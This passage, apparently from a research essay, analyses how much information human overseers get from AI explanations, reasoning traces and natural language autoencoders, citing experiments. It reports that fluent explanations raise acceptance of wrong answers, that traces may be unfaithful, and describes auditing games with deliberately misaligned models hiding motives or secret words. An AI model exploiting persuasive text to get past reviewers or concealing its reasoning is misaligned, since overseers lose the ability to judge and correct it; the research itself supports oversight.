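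The type of question made a much bigger difference. In the experiment on length, the odds of a right answer were at least three quarters lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions. A reviewer who wants to know what an AI system would have done in a slightly different case is asking a counterfactual question, and may answer it incorrectly even with a short and faithful set of rules.

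The study's design partly explains the small effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they excluded people who couldn't do the practice questions. The remaining participants could usually reach the right answer by taking longer.

Judging by the times, people also seem to have skipped much of the text. Suppose a line has six terms, each from a vocabulary of 32, and so holds about 30 bits. At 3.5 seconds a line, people would have been taking in 8 or 9 bits per second, close to the 10 that Zheng and Meister give for human behaviour. At the 1.1 seconds of the later study, the rate would be 27 bits per second. It seems more likely that people scanned for the words describing their alien and ignored the lines without them. One advantage of a decision set is that it lets people do this.

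### Why a named concept slowed readers

Both teams expected names to save time, as chunks do for people who have learned them. Writing out "coughing or checking the news" twice takes ten words, while defining it once as "windy" and using the name twice takes eight. But readers took between 8 and 15 seconds longer to answer when the list used names.

The likely reason is that a reader with one question needs only the rules that lead to its answer. Naming a concept shortens the full list but lengthens the part this reader has to use, because they have to find the definition, remember it and then find the line that uses it. If the meaning is written out instead, one long line may be enough.

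Each definition adds a line to the list, which accounts for some of the delay. With three concepts on average, the definitions should have added 10 or 11 seconds in the 2018 study, most of the delay observed. In 2019 they should have added only 3 or 4 seconds out of 8 to 13. Lage and colleagues suggest that names may make a list harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might help.

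The names were also arbitrary and applied to only one alien, so learning them took more effort than it saved. Lage and colleagues mention earlier work by Ute Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster. But a label that an AI system coins for a single report is more like "windy", because readers have to learn it and can't use it outside that report.

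### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Rule lists are easy to check, but they don't allow for the system itself being wrong about the world. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) included such errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model.

The model used either two features of each apartment or eight, and people saw either its internal calculation or only its prediction. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for ordinary apartments, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

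People who saw how the two-feature model calculated its predictions were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Following the model closely would have helped, because its predictions were more accurate than people's final estimates.

For the test of serious mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives

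3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom the model would predict a price of $816,000, so it adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that hardly anyone in a one-bedroom apartment would want. People who saw the calculation corrected this prediction less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

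Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the disadvantage of showing the calculation. The numbers on the screen might have distracted people from the odd layout, or people might have anchored on their own earlier guess at the model's prediction, which was higher when they understood the model well. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model and removed the guessing step, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. The disadvantage essentially disappeared again when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

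The researchers call this information overload, but three numbers with two significant digits hold only about 20 bits, or two seconds' worth at 10 bits per second, and they stayed the same from one apartment to the next. It seems more likely that the calculation drew attention away from the apartment. The warning appeared on two of the eight test apartments, so its presence or absence carried about 0.8 bits each time, yet it helped people catch the mistake, whereas the three numbers had made them worse at it. However, somebody had already found the problem for them, and a real system would need another way to recognise unusual cases.

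The researchers, experts who were looking for a weakness, saw from the model's formula how much it would overvalue bathrooms and designed the odd apartments accordingly. People who were trying to set a price missed this, even though the formula contained the information they needed.

Overload better describes what happened with the visible eight-feature model. In the first two experiments, people who used it were worst at guessing the model's predictions, deviated most from its good predictions and made the largest errors in price. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

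### When readers stop paying in time

If each extra bit takes a fixed time to read, people with no deadline can absorb a longer explanation by reading for longer. A later experiment on images suggests that they do this only partly. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), 125 people each saw one type of explanation for a program that classifies scenes. Most had to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed", appeared in a picture. The computer then added up the marked concepts' scores to determine which of four classes the program had probably chosen.

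| Concepts to check | Median seconds per image | Seconds per concept | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 | 2.2 | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 | 1.7 | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 | 1.4 | 56.8% | 63.6% |

With four times as many concepts, people took less than three times as long and missed more of them. The researchers used only images for which marking the concepts perfectly would have given the right class, so the explanation contained all the information needed to choose among the four classes, or 2 bits if the classes were equally likely. An accuracy of 64% corresponds to about half a bit if the errors were spread evenly, and that amount hardly changed as the list grew. People who instead saw ten example images for each class reached 60% accuracy in 11.6 seconds per image.

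*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that the vast majority of participants did not read every explanation in detail. Before they saw the AI system's suggestion, people who chose in under two seconds were right 65.4% of the time, and people who took over 20 seconds were right 64.6% of the time. So spending more time doesn't prove that someone has absorbed more information.

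### Adding a deadline

With a deadline, a longer list should cause errors instead of delay. Suppose a reader takes in 10 bits per second and has 30 seconds to give a yes-or-no answer. The reader has just enough time to read a 300-bit list. With a 600-bit list, the reader covers half, finds the relevant rule half the time and otherwise guesses, so accuracy falls to 75%. If yes and no are equally likely, the answer then carries 0.19 bits of information about the truth, compared with 1 bit for the shorter list.

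Lage and colleagues predicted this kind of shift. In their pilot studies, time limits had greatly lowered accuracy, and people answered as time ran out rather than leave a question blank. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested time pressure with similar alien puzzles. In its second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. They scored 1 for choosing the best medicine, 0.5 for a correct but inferior one and 0 for a wrong one.

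| | Score without / with timer | Seconds without / with timer | Poor advice followed without / with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

Without advice, people saved 42 seconds and lost 15 points out of 100. With advice on the screen from the start, their scores barely fell, but they accepted wrong or inferior advice far more often. The AI system was doing more of the work, which could also make a reviewer's score look good under time pressure.

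At a rate of 15 points per 42 seconds, the 24 seconds that four extra concepts took in Lage and colleagues' study would correspond to about 9 points, and the 8 or 9 seconds that eight extra lines took would correspond to about 3 points. These predictions are very rough, because the 15-point loss has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Also, in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, where the same people alternated between blocks with and without timers, the timers saved 22 seconds without lowering unaided scores. People in that experiment kept working quickly after the timers were removed, which may have hidden a loss.

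Swaroop and colleagues kept the rule lists at a similar length, so they didn't test whether a deadline does more harm when the list is long. No published experiment appears to have tested this for rule lists. The closest is *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, in which Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They varied the amount of explanation and allowed either 25 or 12 seconds. The shorter deadline reduced accuracy and the fuller explanation raised it, but the fuller explanation didn't cancel the effect of the deadline.

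Under the simple rate argument, a fuller explanation should have done harm at 12 seconds, or at least helped less. The explanation's content may be why it did not. In a related experiment with 131 students, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found that a fuller display made decisions both faster and more accurate. The display showed which conditions the system had considered and how they would affect each plan, so people had less to work out themselves. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also found faster decisions, and suggests that icons and graphics were the reason, since most earlier studies had used text. Format also mattered in *Less or More* (2025), a study of recommendations on very small screens. Unstructured text delayed people's actions by 4.6 seconds and a structured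 version by only 1.9, although both raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about the same amount.

Consumer research offers better support for the rate argument. In an experiment on information overload, consumers who were short of time made better decisions as they got more information, up to a point, and then made worse ones. This pattern did not appear when they had enough time. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) varied the complexity of industrial tasks instead of the explanation. People took longer with each increase in complexity, but most of the loss of accuracy came with the last increase. People may be able to compensate for extra complexity by slowing down, but only up to some limit, even without a strict deadline.

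More explanation under pressure can also make people more likely to agree with advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in earlier vehicle experiments, fuller explanations mainly helped people accept correct advice and did less to help them reject incorrect advice, which is mostly what an overseer is there to do.

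## Long answers and reasoning traces from language models

In most of those experiments, researchers wrote the explanations or designed the displays. A language model writes its own explanations, in fluent prose and at almost any length, so an overseer can easily receive several hundred words supporting a single answer. If that answer is as likely to be wrong as right, the overseer needs 1 bit of information to judge it without error. Several recent experiments show how much of that bit the extra text provides.

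### Longer explanations and greater confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. Each participant judged 40 answers using only the question and the model's text.

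A model also has an internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer being right, which participants didn't see. To compare this with participants' estimates, the researchers calculated how often each measure was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates were further from the models' actual accuracy than the internal confidence was. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

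In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers controlled both the length of the text and how certain it sounded. Every text opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some texts then gave only the answer (median 9 words). Others added a short explanation (median 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (median 64 to 115 words).

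People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 57% with the 9-word version and 54% with the 115-word version, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. At one bit per character, the longer version holds over 600 bits and the shorter about 50, so the additional 550 or more bits gave readers no usable information about the verdict.

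Steyvers and colleagues think readers processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of quality. They also suggest that because people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, a model trained on their ratings may learn to write text that is more convincing than its answers justify.

The opening phrases also strongly affected people's confidence, even though the researchers had assigned them without regard to whether the model was likely to be right. When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps were narrower than with ordinary explanations. A choice among three phrases holds at most 1.6 bits, so a very short message can help if it reflects the model's confidence. However, this was a reanalysis of existing judgements, and nobody in the experiment used a system that always matched its phrases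 to its confidence.

### Persuasion without information

The data processing inequality limits how much a reader can learn from a text, but not how much the reader believes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, treats the two separately. In the simplest model, a reader forms an impression of how plausible each answer is and accepts those above some threshold. Right answers seem more plausible on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages determines how well the reader can tell them apart, and the threshold determines how often the reader accepts an answer.

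Suppose that half of the answers are right, that impressions follow a bell curve, and that right answers seem, on average, half a standard deviation more plausible than wrong ones. The reader's threshold for accepting an answer lies midway between the two averages. Now suppose a fluent explanation makes every answer, right or wrong, seem one standard deviation more plausible.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Bits per verdict |
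|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.028 |
| With the explanation | 89% | 77% | 56% | 0.019 |

The explanation has the same effect as lowering the reader's threshold for accepting an answer. It adds no information about which answers are right, and it makes the verdict less informative, because a reader who accepts nearly everything gives nearly the same verdict whether an answer is right or wrong. The reader could compensate by setting a higher threshold for answers that come with explanations, but would first have to know how large the effect is.

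*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared real and placebo explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers and made 2,730 judgements of how large the error in a forecast was likely to be. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo, which was an explanation of the forecast for a different week. These differences were not significant. Average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the real explanation and to 3.90 with the placebo, although the placebo's effect fell just short of significance.

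In another task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the figures behind half of the forecasts and asked judges which forecasts were reliable. Without explanations, the judges caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts. With explanations, they caught only 15%, while the share of reliable forecasts they accepted rose from 95% to 98%. A signal detection analysis shows that their ability to tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones hardly changed, going from 1.12 standard deviations to 1.08. Nearly all of the difference came from the judges accepting forecasts more readily. By the same calculation as in the table, the information in each verdict fell from about 0.085 bits to 0.047.

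The explanations came from the same figures the judges already had, so they could make those figures easier to use but could add little information. Instead, they described the corrupted figures as if the figures made sense. Lukassen and colleagues think fluent text might reassure people even more easily, but they didn't test this.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was right half the time. Some of its responses included a one-paragraph explanation, links to sources, or both.

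| Theta's response | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement in both cases, as a lower threshold for agreeing would. People also rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

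Links on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. They give the reader a second source of information, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though people who check may differ in other ways.

Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right and gave no links, 71.4% of people wanted to ask one after seeing the answer alone, compared with 28.2% after an explanation. When Theta was wrong, the figures were 65.3% and 27.6%. The clinicians in Chen, Lin and Huang's model similarly stopped investigating once they had advice, but Theta's advice was often false.

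Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so Brazil has roughly half the continent's people. Readers agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. So some readers noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the answers.

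### Reasoning traces on hard exam problems

Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and it can be several times as long as an ordinary explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether traces help people who can't easily check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online to judge answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full traces are public. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

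The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace in under 250 words, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, up to 250 words on why it was right
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, up to 250 words on why it might be right and another 250 on why it might be wrong

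A second model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations from the problem and the answer. For the one-sided version, it was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. Because every one-sided explanation supported the answer, a reader could learn whether the answer was correct only from how coherent the argument was.

In the table below, precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted.

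| What people saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 0.004 |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.1% | 0.012 |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 0.023 |
| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 0.032 |
| Full trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 0.035 |

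Palod and colleagues report precision, recall and accuracy. The last two columns are not their results but estimates worked out from those figures. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the information in a verdict is

h(share of all answers accepted) − ½ × h(share of right answers accepted) − ½ × h(share of wrong answers accepted)

where h is the entropy function used earlier for the reviewer's verdict. People who saw the full trace accepted 76.0% of right answers and 55.2% of wrong ones, or 65.6% overall. This gives 0.9286 − ½ × 0.7950 − ½ × 0.9922 = 0.035 bits.

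An error-free verdict needs 1 bit, so even the best condition supplied less than 4% of what was needed. A 250-word explanation holds about 1,400 bits of text, and a full-length two-sided explanation holds about twice as many. Nearly all of that text was either irrelevant to whether the answer was right or beyond what these readers could use.

The estimates come from small samples of roughly 190 judgements per condition. With samples this small, random guessing would produce an average estimate of about 0.004 bits, the same as the estimate for the answer alone. The estimates for the full trace and the two-sided explanation are probably too large to come from guessing, but the 0.003-bit difference between them is too small to be meaningful. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and probably more, because each person judged eight answers and many people judged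 the same answers.

### Did only two-sided explanations help?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy figures don't support the second conclusion, because people were right 60.4% of the time with either the full trace or the two-sided explanation.

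Signal detection theory helps explain why the two results look so different. The distance between right and wrong answers was about 0.58 standard deviations with the full trace, 0.54 with the two-sided explanation and 0.19 with the answer alone. So people who saw the trace could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw both sides, but they had a lower threshold for accepting an answer. They accepted 66% of all answers, compared with 57% for people who saw two-sided explanations or the answer alone. The trace appears to have helped people judge the answers while also making them more willing to accept answers in general.

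People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone. The researchers argue that no other explanation did both, but the summary also did, by smaller margins. False trust, their measure of the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when given the two-sided explanation, 46.9% against 55.2% with the full trace. That would matter to an overseer, although the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. If right and wrong answers are equally common, as they were here, two-sided explanations are the better choice whenever accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, accepting a wrong answer would have to do more than nineteen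 times as much harm as rejecting a right one for two-sided explanations to be the better choice.

It isn't clear why two-sided explanations would help. In one of the examples, DeepSeek R1 correctly gave the value of an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case against this answer was that a wrong sign in one step would have given π²/4 + 2, which is true, but the answer contained no such mistake. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell a possible mistake from one the model actually made. Overall, people still accepted more right answers with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone, although a list of possible mistakes could have made them doubt everything. The two-sided explanation could also be twice as long as the one-sided one, and the experiment had no condition with 500 words in favour of the answer to separate the effect of length from the effect of hearing both sides.

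### How much the reader already knew

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to work it out with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how accurate their verdicts were.

| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
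| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who knew the solution did best with the answer alone, which they could compare with their own. They scored much lower with the full trace and the two-sided explanation, perhaps because the extra arguments made them doubt what they knew. But few people knew the solutions, so a score such as 61.5% could mean as few as 8 correct verdicts out of 13.

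The two-sided explanation gave the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust among people who might have solved the problem given time. Among people who couldn't solve it, the full trace did slightly better on both measures, with false trust of 43.9% against 45.9% for the two-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues still recommend two-sided explanations for this group, though they compared them mainly with summaries. Every kind of explanation raised accuracy in both groups, but people who couldn't solve the problem still misjudged more than 40% of the answers.

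After each verdict, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of DeepSeek R1's own traces. Even a trace may not be faithful to the computation behind the answer, so a reader who understands every line may still not know how the model reached it.

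People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers with helpful traces were right, compared with about 44% of the others. Finding a trace helpful was therefore only weak evidence that the answer was right, but people judged answers as if it were strong evidence. They rated the trace after giving their verdict, so they may also have called it helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

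### Errors that readers can find for themselves

Traces may be more useful when readers can check the steps. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, studied this with short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The problems took GPT-5 about four steps on average. The researchers planted a single error in some of its solutions and asked 50 people to find the faulty step, if there was one. They compared six formats, including these three:

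| Format | Faulty steps found | False alarms on sound solutions | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

If half the solutions had contained errors, a verdict based on the plain steps would have carried at least 0.67 bits about whether a solution contained an error. That is about nineteen times the estimate for the full traces on the exam problems. The tasks differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is that most adults can check a step of simple arithmetic, while few can check an integral from an engineering exam.

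People were poor judges of which format helped them. They liked the version with a plan best, although it made errors much harder to find. They most often chose the series of smaller problems as the format that made errors easiest to locate, but it caused the most false alarms.

The figures for the formats are less certain than they look. A result of 95.5% could reflect just 21 successes out of 22. Lim and colleagues also planted errors in the general-knowledge problems for only two of the six formats, which did not include plain steps, so the plain format may have had an easier set of errors. They designed each error to be clear and confined to one place, whereas a model's own mistakes may spread over several steps or be omissions.

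People can miss even a visible error in a short explanation. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people fifteen critical-thinking questions with explanations of 42 to 150 words. For seven of the questions, they changed only the explanation's conclusion, so that it no longer agreed with the reasoning. They estimated that people rejected the wrong answer 25% of the time when the explanation was short, 54% when it was medium-length and 31% when it was long.

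Friedman and colleagues suggest that a medium length may be best. But they didn't show the same question at different lengths, and they had only seven wrong answers across three lengths, which leaves two or three questions for each. The questions at one length may have been easier than those at another. Their estimates are also imprecise, ranging from 36% to 71% for medium texts and from 17% to 49% for long ones.

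Many participants in Lim and colleagues' experiment accepted the conclusion even though a text of at most 150 words contained everything they needed to find the mistake. A record of an AI agent's work can be dozens of times as long, so a contradiction may be much harder to spot. Training models to write steps that people can check might make harder problems more like the experiment's simple arithmetic, but only if readers check the steps.

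## Describing a network's internal state in English

A reasoning trace contains only what a model writes down, and the model may compute much else in reaching its answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are meant to show some of that hidden computation by turning an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA is a form of lossy compression, but its code is English instead of a dictionary of features.

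### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces the loss

L = the average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

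which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, after scaling to length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (the average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. At 0.75, a quarter of the squared error remains.

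The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to a smaller error more likely. The loss doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true, and plain copies of the model produce nonsense at first because they have never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets, listing the features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

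In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE went up. To keep the text readable, the researchers also penalise the verbaliser for drifting from the style it had after the warm start. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the new text with a code designed for the old. It seems to work reasonably well, though the writing still got worse as training went on. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the two models don't appear to be exchanging much information in a hidden code.

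### How many bits a description holds

The verbaliser produces about 500 tokens for each activation. If a token is three quarters of a word, that is about 375 words, or roughly 2,000 bits at one bit per character. The true figure may be higher, since the text is less predictable than ordinary prose. But the verbaliser samples its words partly at random, so some of those bits have nothing to do with the activation.

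An activation of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 3,584 numbers. At the 7 bits per number that Ayonrinde and colleagues used for GPT-2, it takes about 25,000 bits, so a description is about a twelfth as long. If the numbers were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, the rate-distortion function would be

R = (3,584 / 2) × log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

and an FVE of 0.75 would take at least 3,584 bits. NLAs for open models reach 0.75 or more with descriptions of perhaps 2,000 bits. The numbers in an activation must therefore depend heavily on one another, and the reconstructor, which contains much of the original model, can fill in what usually goes together.

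Each description covers the model's state at a single token and takes about a minute and a half to read. The 5,000-word log of the overnight migration has about 6,700 tokens. Describing every one would produce 2.5 million words, which would take 174 hours to read, compared with 21 minutes for the log itself. Computing power is also a constraint, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

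### A bug that the descriptions helped to find

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In one such transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

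This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The useful part of this text was the name of a language, which is only a few bits. The name recurred at many tokens, so a mistake in any one description mattered little.

Anthropic also tested NLAs in an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. Without access to the model's training data, the agent found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, according to the company's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

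### Invented details

Descriptions often get the subject right and the details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes, because they found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more reliable than those appearing once.

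*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how informative and how accurate the descriptions were for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model that saw only the description answered questions about the source text and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. A second judge compared each claim in the description with the source.

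| Model described | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Picking one of ten equally likely continuations takes 3.3 bits, and 98% accuracy corresponds to about 3.1 bits. So the description contains nearly all the information needed for that choice, even though the source doesn't support most of its claims. The last column overstates how much is false, because a claim the source doesn't support can still be a correct guess about what comes next. But many claims are plainly wrong. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description had "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

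Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved.

### Why false details survive training

The reconstructor trains alongside the verbaliser and can learn how reliable the verbaliser's descriptions are. Suppose a yes-or-no detail shifts the activation by a distance a in one of two opposite, equally likely directions, and the description gives the detail correctly with probability q. The best estimate moves only (2q − 1)a in the reported direction, which reduces the average squared error by (2q − 1)²a². This reduction is never negative, so an unreliable detail doesn't increase the average error if the reconstructor has learned how often it is correct. A detail that is correct 75% of the time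 removes a quarter of the squared error due to that detail.

A person who takes the same detail at face value gains nothing by this measure. Their error is zero three quarters of the time and (2a)² otherwise, which averages a², the same as with no report. Likewise, an invented name from the right dynasty can help the reconstructor, which may have learned to treat it as a sign of the dynasty, but it misleads a reader who believes it. In line with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false ones. Deleting true claims harmed it most, but the effect was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

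Training can also fail to reward a description for true information. Lek and colleagues show that when activations and estimates have length 1, the lowest possible average error for a given description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that the description fits. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. With no description, μ is zero and the error is 2. A description that says "left or right" supplies exactly 1 bit, but the two remaining directions cancel out, so μ is still zero and the error is still 2. A description that says "up or right" also supplies 1 bit, and it lowers the error to 0.59. The loss rewards a bit only when the activations it groups together are close to each other.

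In Lek and colleagues' own version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the description to clean up a noisy copy of the activation. A description then earns a reward for ruling out "up" and "down", because the noisy copy often leaves those directions plausible. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information, with fewer writing defects and a smaller rise in unsupported claims. However, it still rewards predicting the activation and doesn't directly reward truth.

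### Better reconstruction, worse audits

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether more training makes an NLA a better auditing tool, as it would if reconstruction measured usefulness. They trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds each. Some tests concerned things the model's activations reflect but the model reports poorly when asked, such as the period a book was written in or the age of a blog's author. Others concerned the model's behaviour, such as whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

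Every score rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. Scores for the effect of hints and for bloggers' ages stayed about level. Scores for estimating a book's date and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to an auditor may be replaced by details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

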